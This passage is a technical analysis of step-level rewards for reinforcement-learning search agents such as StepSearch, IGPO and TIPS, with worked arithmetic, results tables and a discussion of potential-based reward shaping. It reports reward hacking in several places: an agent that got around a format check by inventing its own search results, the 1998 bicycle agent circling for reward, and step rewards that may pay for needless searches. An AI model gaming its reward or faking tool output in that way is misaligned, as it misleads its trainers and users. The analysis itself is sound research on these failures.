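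Jin and colleagues argue that the answer reward is enough to teach good queries, because retrieving the right information makes a right answer more likely, and that the bonus may pull the agent away from the search behavior it would otherwise have learned. The first point is plausible for questions the agent sometimes gets right, but less convincing when every attempt fails, since good and bad searches then earn the same answer reward. The published results don't include search counts or query quality for the agents with the bonus, so it isn't clear whether the bonus failed to improve their searching or improved it without improving their answers.

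Another possible explanation is that the bonus is added to the total reward for the attempt, so GRPO spreads its effect over every token the model wrote. Suppose all five attempts at a question are wrong but well formatted, and only one retrieved the answer. With the 3B weights, that attempt gets a reward of 0.3 and the other four get 0.2. The mean is 0.22 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the attempt with the bonus gets an advantage of +2, the same as a single correct answer among five. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a bonus of 0.01 would have had the same effect. The update reinforces the good query, the failure to use what it found, and the wrong answer equally.

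The bonus has much less effect in a group with some right answers. If the five fragrance attempts are all well formatted, their rewards are 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the bonus raises the "McComb" attempt's advantage from −0.82 to −0.64. The advantage is still negative, so the attempt's two good queries still become less likely.

This arithmetic applies to GRPO, but the largest drop in accuracy came with PPO, where the absolute size of the bonus matters more. Jin and colleagues found that the 7B PPO agent became less accurate as the bonus grew. At the largest setting, a wrong answer could earn 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, almost as much as a right one and more than a right answer in the wrong format. A drop at that setting is unsurprising, and it is little evidence about smaller or better-targeted retrieval rewards, some of which helped in later experiments.

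A similar bonus worked for AutoRefine, an agent that writes notes on what it has retrieved before it continues. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Search and Refine During Think*, gave it a reward of 0.1 when its answer scored zero but its notes contained every word of the reference answer. For the 3B base model trained with GRPO, this raised the average from 0.376 to 0.405. That gain of 0.029 is about the size of the 0.028 shift when the 7B Search-R1 agent was rerun, and AutoRefine also used a different prompt and an F1 answer reward. Still, the difference from Jin and colleagues' result makes sense. AutoRefine has to pick the answer out of the passages and write it down to earn its bonus, which is much closer to answering correctly, while Jin and colleagues' agent could earn its bonus without using the passage at all.

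## StepSearch: paying each search for new evidence

*StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also rewards agents for finding intermediate facts, which Jin and colleagues' retrieval bonus did not. It scores each search by how much closer the search brings the agent to a set of documents known to be necessary, and it subtracts points for fetching the same pages twice. The agents start from the same 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models that Search-R1 used and train with PPO, using code adapted from Search-R1. The paper was released in May 2025, and most of the same team published a revised version at the EMNLP conference that November (Zheng, An and colleagues, 2025).

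### Building the reference queries

To score a search this way, the trainers have to know in advance which documents a question needs. MuSiQue suits this because every part of its composite questions has its own answer and supporting document.

Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn each question's parts into a coherent chain of sub-questions and answers, and to write several search queries for each sub-question. They added reworded versions of the queries, ran them all through several sources, such as Google, Bing and the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and kept only those that returned valid results from at least half of the sources. This left about 60,000 reference queries for 19,000 training questions.

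GPT-4o's own knowledge probably matters little here. When Zheng and colleagues had the open model Qwen2.5-72B write the queries instead, its queries found 72.8% of the needed documents with three passages returned per search, compared with 73.0% for GPT-4o's.

During training, the agent searches a small collection of MuSiQue documents, about 0.35% the size of the Wikipedia collection used for testing. The instructions published with Zheng and colleagues' code require the supporting documents to match those in the collection exactly. This would be hard to arrange on the open web, where nobody has a complete list of the pages that would answer a question.

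### Two rewards at the end of the attempt

The answer reward is the F1 score of the final answer if the attempt follows the required format, and 0 if it doesn't. The format requires at least one round of reasoning and searching, which Jin and colleagues' format check did not. An agent that answers correctly from memory without searching therefore gets no answer reward. StepSearch's prompt also encourages searching by telling the model to keep repeating a loop of thinking and searching until it has solved the question.

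For each sub-question, the search-key reward takes the highest F1 score between any query the agent wrote and any reference query for that sub-question. It then averages these scores.

One printed example is a question about the county and state of the city where the radio station KBQI is located. The agent searched for "where is KBQI located" and then "Albuquerque county and state". Suppose the first query matches a reference query exactly, giving it an F1 of 1, and the closest reference for the second is "Albuquerque county New Mexico". The second query and its reference have four words each and share two, so the F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. The search-key reward is the average, (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Wang and colleagues multiply this by a scale factor and add it to the answer reward.

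The search-key reward uses only the best match, so extra queries can never lower it. It also depends only on how the agent words its queries, regardless of what they return.

### The reward for each search

The step reward for a search is its information gain minus a redundancy penalty.

To compute the gain, the trainers compare the passages a search returned with each document the question needs. The measure is cosine similarity over TF–IDF vectors, which scores two texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. For each needed document, they keep a record of the best similarity the agent has achieved so far, starting at 0. If a new search beats the record, the improvement counts towards the gain, and otherwise that document adds nothing. The gain is the average improvement over all the needed documents:

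gain = average over needed documents of max(new similarity − best earlier similarity, 0)

The penalty is the share of the returned passages that an earlier search in the same attempt had already returned.

Take a question that needs two documents, A and B, and an agent that makes three searches.

| Search | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Gain | Penalty | Step reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
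| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 (same pages) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 |
| 3 (new pages) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

Both records start at 0, so the first search's gain is (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5. The second search beats neither record, and all its pages are repeats. The third scores below the record on A, which adds nothing, but raises the record on B from 0.2 to 0.9, so its gain is (0 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.35.

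The gains sum to 0.85, which is the average of the final records, (0.8 + 0.9) / 2. The two are always equal because each gain is the amount by which a search raised that average. The total gain therefore depends only on how well the agent ends up covering the needed documents, so an agent can't increase it by splitting one good search into several. That removes one way to exploit the reward, but adding the reward may still change which behaviour is best overall.

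The penalty is large compared with the gains. The gains in an attempt can total at most 1, while a single search that returns only old passages receives a penalty of 1. If one of three passages is a repeat, the search needs a gain of more than 0.33 to offset the penalty.

Wang and colleagues added the penalty after seeing agents waste searches on confirming what they had already found. In an early training example, the agent searched for the Eastwood Park Historic District and learned that it was in Minot, North Dakota. It then searched for the district's location and got back two of the same three pages, which would bring a penalty of 0.67. The penalty applies to sensible checks as well as confused repeats, so the fragrance agent's third search, for McComb's location, could have lost points under StepSearch if it had returned passages the agent had already seen.

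StepSearch puts each step reward on the last token of the search round that earned it, and the answer and search-key rewards on the last token of the attempt. PPO credits a token with the rewards that follow it, minus the value function's prediction. In the three-search example, ignoring the final rewards and any discounting, the remaining step rewards total −0.15 at the first search, −0.65 at the second and +0.35 at the third. The third query gets no credit for what the first one found, but the first query's total includes the penalty for the later repeat. How much that penalty lowers the first query's credit depends on the value function's prediction.

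The reward also measures how closely retrieved pages resemble particular documents, which is only a proxy for what the agent has learned. A page that states the right fact in other words may score low, and an agent that already knows a fact still earns the full gain for retrieving it. The agent can also earn the reward without reading the page properly. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the agent had to name the father of Empress Wang's husband. Its first search returned pages on several imperial women. Two of them mentioned the husband, the emperor Yang Pu, and one of those also named his father, Yang Xingmi. The agent followed the top result, about a different Empress Wang, and gave a wrong answer. Its first search would probably still have earned a good step reward.

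### Accuracy against answer-only training

Zheng and colleagues report that StepSearch beat other search agents trained with reinforcement learning by 11.2 percentage points at 3B and 4.2 at 7B. The best-known of those agents, Search-R1, was trained on about 170,000 questions from other data sets, while StepSearch used 19,000 from MuSiQue. A closer comparison is with agents that Wang and colleagues trained themselves with ordinary PPO or GRPO, rewarding only the answer's F1 score. The table shows exact match for base models, with Wikipedia as the document collection.

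| Model and training | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, published Search-R1 | 0.432 | 0.350 | 0.206 | 0.430 | 0.355 |
| 7B, GRPO, answer only | 0.351 | 0.266 | 0.202 | 0.400 | 0.305 |
| 7B, PPO, answer only | 0.374 | 0.282 | 0.198 | 0.432 | 0.322 |
| 7B, StepSearch | 0.380 | 0.385 | 0.216 | 0.467 | 0.362 |
| 3B, published Search-R1 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.081 | 0.176 | 0.194 |
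| 3B, GRPO, answer only | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.114 | 0.224 | 0.213 |
| 3B, PPO, answer only | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.090 | 0.176 | 0.179 |
| 3B, StepSearch | 0.329 | 0.339 | 0.181 | 0.328 | 0.294 |

At 7B, StepSearch's average is less than 0.01 above published Search-R1's. Search-R1 is well ahead on HotpotQA, which was in its training data. StepSearch's average is 0.04 above answer-only PPO's, so the comparison with Search-R1 may understate the benefit of the step rewards because the training data differ. Most of the gain over PPO comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where StepSearch leads by 0.103. Its lead is only 0.006 on HotpotQA and about four questions on Bamboogle.

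The 3B gain is larger and more even, at least 0.09 over PPO on every question set. The reward for new evidence may explain less of this gain than it seems to. Jin and colleagues' format reward, which gave no credit for finding anything, helped the same 3B base model by a similar amount on these four sets. Their agent was trained on different questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but several kinds of extra reward may help a small base model.

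The reduction in training questions from 170,000 to StepSearch's 19,000 is less impressive than it looks. With batches of 256 over 500 steps, training would have gone through the smaller set nearly seven times. Jin and colleagues' 3B agent also did almost as well with 10,000 questions as with the full set, without any reward for retrieval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how StepSearch would do with as much data as Search-R1.

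The published Search-R1 models were also trained with an exact-match reward, while StepSearch's answer reward is F1. Changing only that reward affected accuracy in the 0.8B experiments by Jayadas and colleagues. Those agents trained only on MuSiQue, without step rewards, and the best of the nine runs scored 0.352 over seven question sets, up from 0.092 before training. A model can evidently learn a good deal about searching from MuSiQue with only an answer reward.

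Zheng and colleagues also connected the trained agents to live web search. The 3B base StepSearch agent rose from 0.328 to 0.502 on Bamboogle, and it averaged 0.369 over the four sets, compared with 0.282 for Search-R1. Among the 7B base models, Search-R1 was slightly ahead, at 0.459 to StepSearch's 0.446. What the smaller model learned from step rewards therefore carried over to another search engine, but the larger base model gained no clear advantage from them there.

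Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, tested the 7B instruct agents with a different retriever, again on Wikipedia. StepSearch averaged 0.316 over the same four multi-hop sets and Search-R1 averaged 0.299, a gap of under 0.02, compared with nearly 0.03 in Zheng and colleagues' results. StepSearch's largest lead was again on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 0.404 to 0.349, and the two tied on Bamboogle. The advantage on 2WikiMultiHopQA looks real, since it appeared with two retrievers and against both kinds of baseline.

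### Which parts of the reward mattered

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time for the 7B agents and added them one at a time for the 3B agents, always keeping the answer reward. The table gives the average exact match over the same four question sets.

| Rewards in addition to the answer | 7B base | 3B base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.322 | 0.179 |
| Search-key | 0.324 | 0.199 |
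| Penalty | – | 0.190 |
| Gain | – | 0.298 |
| Search-key and gain | 0.315 | – |
| Search-key and penalty | 0.340 | – |
| Gain and penalty | 0.357 | 0.300 |
| All three | 0.362 | 0.294 |

The search-key reward did little at either model size. At 7B, dropping it raised exact match on HotpotQA from 0.380 to 0.404 and on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 0.385 to 0.388, but lowered exact match on the other two sets. At 3B, the average was slightly higher without this reward. The 60,000 reference queries may therefore have been unnecessary, although the step reward still needs the reference documents.

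The two parts of the step reward, the gain and the penalty, had different effects at 3B and 7B. At 3B, the gain alone produced almost all of the improvement, and the penalty alone added about 0.01. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty doesn't improve searching by itself. At 7B, adding the gain alone to the search-key reward left the agent at 0.315, no better than with no step reward, while adding the penalty alone brought it to 0.340. Only adding both gave a clear improvement. Perhaps the 7B model could already find evidence and mostly needed to stop repeating itself, while the 3B model still had to learn to find a second document.

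Each result comes from a single run, so the order of the middle rows at 7B could easily change. At 3B, though, the differences between agents with and without the gain are far bigger than the shifts seen when Search-R1 was rerun.

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the 3B model for correct answers to the sub-questions. It averaged 0.280, nearly as high as with the reward for retrieving documents. This again suggests that the small model benefits from almost any credit for partial progress.

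With the search-key reward as the only addition to the answer reward, the agent at first learned faster, but training was more likely to collapse. In one printed attempt, the question was when the leader who wanted to unify Germany was born. The agent made one proper search, then wrote a query for Otto von Bismarck's birth date with a broken closing marker, so the software never ran it. The agent made up the search results itself, repeated the broken query several times, and answered 1 April 1815. (That is in fact Bismarck's date of birth, though the data set's reference answer is 1862.)

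Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model getting around the format check. The search-key reward would have done little to encourage the agent to wait for real results, since it scores only a query's wording. The information gain is harder to fake because it depends on the passages the search engine returned.

### Rewarded searches, but not always more of them

A model rewarded for individual searches might make more of them. Zheng and colleagues counted every query the agents made on MuSiQue's development questions. They call a search effective if it helped find a needed document, and recall is the share of needed documents found.

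| Base model | Total queries | Effective searches | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B Search-R1 | 7,585 | 45% | 81% |
| 7B StepSearch | 5,870 | 68% | 85% |
| 3B Search-R1 | 5,384 | 40% | 64% |
| 3B StepSearch | 5,712 | 59% | 83% |

At 7B, the agent trained with step rewards made 23% fewer searches than the agent rewarded only for answers, and still found slightly more of the evidence. This fits the reward formula, which gives zero or negative reward to a search that finds nothing new. At 3B, however, the agent with step rewards made 6% more searches. In Wang and colleagues' training curves, StepSearch reached higher accuracy than PPO in fewer rounds and with shorter outputs.

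The comparison favours StepSearch because it used the document collection StepSearch had trained with. It also can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training questions. But it shows that the number of searches doesn't reliably indicate whether searching was rewarded.

The training incentives can explain why StepSearch agents search, whether or not searching helps them answer. The format rule requires the first search, and later searches earn reward by retrieving new documents. Both incentives apply even when the agent already knows the answer. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the agent's searches about a medieval Serbian ruler did not find the name of the child it was looking for, and it answered from memory. They ask whether every question needs a search, but under their format rule an agent that doesn't search gets no answer reward.

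### ReasonRAG: preferences between steps

In *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that ReasonRAG, an agent trained on individual steps, beat Search-R1 with far less training data. ReasonRAG can write a query, extract evidence from the results or give an answer. It learns by comparing alternative next steps from the same point in an attempt.

GPT-4o generated the steps. Zhang and colleagues had it explore many ways of answering questions from PopQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which produced a branching tree of attempts for each question. They valued a step by how well the attempts that continued from it turned out:

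value of a step = average over continuations of (F1 of the answer × α^(number of steps))

Here α is at most 1, so longer attempts count for less. If α were 0.9, a correct answer after three steps would be worth 0.73 and one after five steps 0.59. A language model also used the reference answer to estimate how well a partial attempt was going, so that not every branch had to be completed.

This gave 13,289 pairs of better and worse steps from 4,603 questions. Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better step in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The model doesn't search during this training. Only about a quarter of the pairs concern queries, while 43% concern answers and the rest evidence extraction.

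ReasonRAG averaged 0.344 exact match over five question sets, compared with 0.328 for Search-R1. Zhang and colleagues count about 5,000 training questions for ReasonRAG and 90,000 for Search-R1, though Kim and colleagues put Search-R1's total at roughly 170,000.

ReasonRAG and Search-R1 differ in much more than their rewards, although the title presents the comparison as one of rewards. ReasonRAG trained offline on fixed pairs, using steps written by a stronger model, while Search-R1 trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts with a live search tool. ReasonRAG's training questions included PopQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two of the five test sets, and Search-R1's did not. ReasonRAG also has a separate stage for extracting evidence, and the Search-R1 agent was a model downloaded from Hugging Face.

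When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model only to imitate the preferred steps, it averaged just 0.239. The contrast with worse steps evidently helped, so copying GPT-4o can't be the whole explanation.

They also trained a version of ReasonRAG with outcome-only reward, following Search-R1's method. With the same 5,000 questions it averaged 0.213, slightly below the untrained model's 0.220. With 10,000 questions it reached 0.320. Both runs kept ReasonRAG's workflow, and the smaller run also kept its questions, but the outcome-only agent had to generate its own attempts without GPT-4o's help. The rise from 0.213 to 0.320 also suggests that the smaller run ended before the agent had learned much, so the gap at 5,000 questions is a poor measure of the reward's effect.

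ReasonRAG's scores are also of little use for judging the effect of rewarding evidence, because it values a query by whether the query leads to a correct answer. That makes ReasonRAG closer to the step-level credit in Tree-GRPO than to StepSearch's reward for retrieval. Its discount for length even favors searching less. Kim and colleagues describe both ReasonRAG and StepSearch as scoring each step against the final answer. This is right for ReasonRAG but overlooks StepSearch's comparison of retrieved pages with reference documents.

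When Kim and colleagues tested the published agents with the same retriever, ReasonRAG's lead over Search-R1 shrank to 0.326 against 0.320. That lead comes from Bamboogle, where ReasonRAG answered six more of the 125 questions correctly. Without Bamboogle, Search-R1 is slightly ahead, at 0.316 to 0.312.

Kim and colleagues' own agent, PRO-Step, comes closer to isolating the effect of judging the steps themselves. It also learns from pairs of steps with DPO, but the value of a step partly depends on a second model's judgement of whether the step is sound and the retrieved text supports it. They varied only the weight of this judgement. Without it, the agent averaged 0.327 over the five sets. Weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 gave 0.345, 0.314 and 0.334. The benefit is uncertain, since a weight of 0.3 raised the average by 0.018 but a weight of 0.5 lowered it by 0.013.

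The instructions for labelling the judge's training data also require an answer to be marked bad if no successful search came before it. A model trained on these verdicts has an incentive to search even when it already knows the answer. StepSearch's format rule gives its agents a similar incentive.

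## Rewarding a rise in the probability of the right answer

StepSearch can score a search only when someone has listed the documents needed to answer the question. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposed a step-level reward that requires only the reference answer. The method, IGPO, measures the probability the model assigns to that answer after each search and rewards the search according to the change.

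### How IGPO scores a search

The model doesn't have to produce an answer for this check. The software takes the attempt so far, adds a stock sentence saying that there is now enough information, appends the reference answer, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each of the answer's tokens. The reward for search *t* is

*r*ₜ = log *p*(answer | attempt up to search *t*) − log *p*(answer | attempt up to search *t* − 1)

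where log *p* is the average log-probability per token, so a long answer doesn't score lower just for being long.

Here is how this might work for the three searches in the fragrance example. The probabilities are invented.

| Search | Probability before | Probability after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curious | 0.02 | 0.10 | +1.61 |
| Spears's birthplace | 0.10 | 0.80 | +2.08 |
| McComb's location | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.05 |

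The first search raises the probability by only 0.08, but that is a fivefold increase, so its reward is nearly as large as the second's. Rewarding proportional increases suits multi-hop questions, where the first search often finds only one of the facts needed. Wang, Dai and colleagues also tried rewarding the change in plain probability, which did slightly worse (an F1 of 0.594 instead of 0.602 for the 7B model).

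IGPO then normalises the rewards as GRPO does, pooling the search rewards from all attempts at the question. It separately normalises the answer rewards, which are F1 scores with a penalty for broken format. Each turn's tokens get that turn's normalised reward plus those of all later turns. Suppose the search rewards in the group have a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the right answer has a normalised reward of +1.22. The third search then gets −1.05 + 1.22 = +0.17, the second gets 1.08 + 0.17 = +1.25, and the first gets 0.61 + 1.25 = +1.86. Ordinary GRPO would give all three searches +1.22, including the redundant one.

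### IGPO's results

The agents used live Google searches both in training and when answering the test questions, with a limit of ten turns. The main comparison is with GRPO under the same settings. The table shows average F1 over the seven question sets, four of which supplied training questions.

| Reward | 3B instruct | 7B instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only (GRPO) | 0.323 | 0.519 |
| Information gain only | 0.346 | 0.535 |
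| Both (IGPO) | 0.489 | 0.602 |

At 7B, IGPO beat GRPO by an average of 0.11 on the four multi-hop sets and 0.05 on the other three. It also beat DeepResearcher's published score of 0.539. IGPO's lead over Search-R1 and StepSearch is less informative, because Wang, Dai and colleagues copied those agents' scores from earlier papers.

The agents trained on information gain alone did slightly better than those trained on answers alone. Wang, Dai and colleagues conclude that the reward is not subject to reward hacking, meaning that a model can't raise it without getting better at the task. The result rules out a complete collapse, but an agent could still make needless searches to earn reward without becoming less accurate. The ablation reports only F1, so it wouldn't show this.

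They also tested whether the agents' reasoning supported their answers. For questions that the IGPO and GRPO agents had both answered correctly, they removed the final answers from the agents' attempts and had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer the answers from the remaining text. It succeeded on 92.0% of the 7B IGPO agent's attempts and 89.0% of the GRPO agent's. This suggests that the IGPO agent's attempts contained slightly more of the needed evidence.

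IGPO does badly when the reference answer is only one of several right ones. One HotpotQA training question asks who wrote "Childhood", without saying which book. A search that found Nathalie Sarraute, who wrote a book of that name, got −0.81 because the data set lists a different author. An answer-only reward would also treat Sarraute as a wrong answer, but IGPO also discourages the specific search that found her.

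### Comparing real results with random ones

IGPO compares the model's confidence before and after a whole turn, which includes both reasoning and a search. If the model guesses "McComb, Mississippi" in its reasoning and then makes a useless search, the probability of the answer may rise anyway, and the search gets the credit. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) criticises IGPO for mixing the effects of reasoning and search.

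Their alternative keeps the reasoning and the query fixed and changes only what the search returned. The software measures the probability of the reference answer with the real passages. It then swaps in passages retrieved for other questions, along with the notes the model wrote on those passages, and measures again. The gain is the log-probability with the real passages minus the average log-probability over three such swaps.

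In one example, the question is who was the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The log-probability of the answer was −1.82 with the real passages, which name Wilhelm Wundt and his father Maximilian, and averaged −3.54 with random passages. The real passages thus produced a gain of 1.72, making each token of the answer about 5.6 times as probable.

Comparing with no passages, rather than random ones, also changes the length of the text, which can affect the probabilities. When Liang and colleagues tried this with the 3B base model, exact match averaged 0.403, the same as without the step reward. With random passages, it averaged 0.430.

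The gain affects only the tokens of the query. Each gets the attempt's usual GRPO advantage plus 0.3 × gain / (number of tokens in the query). This can distinguish between attempts that all answer wrongly. In one group, all five attempts failed to name the director of the film that won Best Picture for 1994. One attempt found a passage naming *Forrest Gump* and its director, Robert Zemeckis, but answered with the producer's name. Another searched for "best picture movies" and guessed Steven Spielberg. Their first searches had gains of 1.58 and 0.08, so training reinforced only the first attempt's opening query. All attempts failed on about 58% of questions at the start of training and on 10% by step 200.

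Small gains are unreliable when the model already knows the answer. A sensible search for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed returned a passage that mentioned both 1887 and 1889. This passage made the model less sure of 1889, the correct year, than random passages did, so the gain was −0.24. IG-Search therefore ignores gains between −0.5 and 0.5.

IG-Search builds on AutoRefine and keeps its rewards for the answer and the notes, so AutoRefine is a close baseline. Averaged over three training runs each, the 3B base agents scored 0.430 with IG-Search and 0.405 with AutoRefine. On single-fact questions, the IG-Search agent averaged 1.3 searches to AutoRefine's 2.0, so the reward for useful searches apparently taught it to skip some unnecessary ones. On multi-hop questions, IG-Search averaged 2.4 searches and AutoRefine 2.3.

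### Which model should measure the gain?

In IGPO, the model being trained also measures the gain, so the same search can earn a different reward later in training. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model instead. Dou's reasons are that the reward doesn't drift as the agent changes, the measurements are stable and reproducible, and GRPO already uses the same frozen model to penalize the agent for moving away from it.

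CIGPO's agent picks documents from a fixed pool and reads them, in at most three turns, without writing any queries. Dou trained a 3B instruct model on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with and without the information-gain reward. The GRPO agent, trained without it, reached an F1 of 0.430 after 50 steps and then collapsed. By step 150, all its outputs broke the required format and received a penalty of −2, so the rewards within each group were equal and gave the model no signal to recover from. The CIGPO agent avoided this collapse and reached an F1 of 0.518 by step 200, although its exact match had fallen from 0.242 at step 100 to 0.150.

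Dou's groups had two attempts, compared with 16 for IGPO, so ties were probably much more common. The −2 penalty also applied to answering without reading any documents. Both agents therefore had a direct incentive to gather information, whether or not it improved their answers.

*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the measuring model should stay frozen. Its method also rewards the rise in the answer's log-probability, measured with a copy of the agent, but refreshes the copy periodically. Refreshing it about every 200 steps worked best for the two models tested. Keeping the original copy for all 500 steps did worse, though still better than PPO with only the answer reward. When Llama 3.1 8B measured the gain instead, the 7B agent's exact match fell from 0.417 to 0.290. A passage that helps one model evidently doesn't always help another, and a frozen copy may have the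 same problem once the agent has changed enough.

With a refreshed copy, TIPS averaged 0.417 at 7B and 0.336 at 3B, compared with 0.373 and 0.302 for answer-only PPO. At 7B the gain was 0.07 on multi-hop questions and 0.01 on the rest. During training, the mean response was longer for TIPS than for PPO at 7B (1,607 tokens versus 810) but shorter at 3B (552 versus 1,367). This is another sign, though a rough one, that step rewards don't reliably make agents search more.

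### When searching pays even if it doesn't help

An agent rewarded for a useful step can learn to take that step for its own sake. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on reward shaping (adding extra rewards to guide learning) describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent was learning to ride a bicycle. The experimenters rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, earning the reward on every lap.

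Xie and colleagues similarly gave a 7B PPO agent a small fixed reward for every search that ran without an error, whatever it found. Its exact match score averaged 0.295, well below the 0.373 of the agent rewarded only for answers. They report only accuracy for this agent, so it isn't clear whether the agent made extra searches to collect the reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. For a search agent, the state is everything in the attempt so far. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, add the reward

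*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount for delay. The theorem is that the best policies (rules for choosing actions) with the extra reward are exactly the best policies without it. The γ in the formula must match the one used in training. If there is no discount, so γ = 1, the potential must also be zero when the attempt ends.

The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. Over an attempt with three steps, the extra rewards add up to

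[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + [Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀)

Every attempt at a question starts from the same state, so Φ(*s*₀) is the same for all of them. If the final potential Φ(*s*₃) is zero, every attempt gets the same total extra reward, which therefore can't favour one policy over another. For the bicycle, the potential could be closeness to the goal. Riding away would lose as much reward as riding back gained, so a full circle would add no reward overall.

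Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary unless one assumes more about the environment, because any other extra reward can give a worse policy the highest total reward.

Suppose one agent answers from memory and is right 90% of the time. Another searches and retrieves 80% of the evidence, so its evidence coverage is 0.8, but it is right only 85% of the time, perhaps because some passages mislead it. Suppose also that training adds a bonus of 0.25 times coverage.

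| Agent | Answer reward | Bonus | Total | Total with final correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers from memory | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Searches | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.85 |

The bonus reverses the order, so training now favours the agent that answers worse. Any weight above 0.0625 would do this, since 0.0625 × 0.8 equals the difference of 0.05. To meet the theorem's condition, the potential of 0.20 must return to zero when the attempt ends, so 0.20 is subtracted at the last step. Searching is then worth 0.85 again, and it increases the total reward only if it improves the answer.

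The drawback of the correction is that five attempts that all end in wrong answers again get the same total reward, however much evidence each one found. Breaking such ties was a main reason for adding step rewards. The theorem is also only about the best policies, and a real training run may stop well short of them, so even a correctly shaped reward could affect which habits a model ends up with.

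### Do the step rewards meet the conditions?

StepSearch's gains are nearly in the right form, a difference of potentials, where the potential is the average of the agent's best similarity scores. But StepSearch doesn't subtract the final potential, so the agent keeps a bonus equal to its final coverage. Taken at face value, this means the searching agent in the example would earn 0.85 + 0.80 = 1.65. The agent that answers from memory would earn nothing, because StepSearch's format rule requires a search. The penalty for repeated pages isn't a difference of potentials either, though unlike the bonus, it discourages searching.

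TIPS was designed around the theorem. Its potential is a constant times the log-probability of a right answer, and it uses no discount. Xie and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same, but their proof assumes that the final potential is zero. Contrary to what they say, subtracting a constant can't always achieve this, because attempts end with different potentials. If the right answer has a probability of 0.8 at the end of one attempt and 0.1 at the end of another, no single constant brings both potentials to zero.

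The published pseudocode for the scoring step includes only the changes from one turn to the next, with no correction at the end. If the training code does the same, an agent earns extra for finishing with good evidence in its context, even if its answer is wrong. Rewards are scaled so that the average turn's reward is about 0.2 in size, compared with 1 for a right answer, so two helpful searches could earn around 0.4.

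Adding the correction might also remove some of TIPS's advantage over PPO, which may come partly from breaking the theorem's condition. Under TIPS's settings, a query's credit would be the answer reward minus the potential before the query, regardless of what the query retrieved. The step rewards could still make learning less noisy, which Xie and colleagues give as part of the reason these rewards help, but they would no longer favour the better of two queries that led to the same answer.

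Xie and colleagues also tested a version that rewards a turn only for reaching a new highest potential, much as StepSearch does with similarity. Their argument that this also preserves the best policies fails. They say the total reward depends only on the highest potentials reached before the turn and by the end, but the highest potential reached by the end depends on what the agent searches for. This version scored 0.352, below answer-only PPO.

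IGPO has the same problem with the final potential. Before normalisation, its search rewards add up to the rise in the answer's log-probability over the whole attempt, and the agent keeps that total. This probably does less harm than a coverage bonus. If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, searching can add at most log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, to that total, whereas StepSearch would still give full credit for retrieving documents the model didn't need.

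IGPO's group normalisation breaks the guarantee in another way. GRPO ordinarily subtracts the group mean once per attempt, which affects every attempt equally. IGPO subtracts the mean search reward once per *search*. If an attempt has *n* searches with a total gain of *G*, and the group's search rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its normalised search rewards add up to

(*G* − *n*μ) / σ

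The total now depends on both the number of searches and what they achieved. In the fragrance example, *G* was 3.64 and μ and σ were both 1, so the three searches add up to 0.64. An attempt that reached the same final probability in two searches would get 1.64. When the average search helps, each additional search brings a deduction from the total, which may discourage useless searches but could also discourage a necessary third search that adds less than the first two.

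When the average search lowers the probability of the right answer, the incentive reverses. Suppose μ is −0.2 and σ is 0.5. A search that changes nothing then earns (0 + 0.2) / 0.5 = +0.4. The average could be negative when the model already knows the answer and retrieved passages make it less sure, as in the Eiffel Tower example. IGPO could therefore reward empty searches on the questions where searching is least useful. Adding up search rewards can't show whether trained agents respond to this incentive. That would require counting their searches on questions whose answers they already know.

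*A²TGPO* (2026) compares each search only with searches at the same position in other attempts at the same question, so a third search isn't scored lower just because first searches tend to be more informative. But a third search that lowers the probability of the right answer can earn a positive reward if the other third searches lowered it more.

IG-Search's gains compare real passages with random ones instead of one state with the next, so they don't come from a potential. If random passages would make the model less sure of an answer it already knows, a search that does nothing can have a positive gain. Ignoring small gains removes some of this reward, but the theorem still doesn't apply to IG-Search.

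### Guards against paid-for searching

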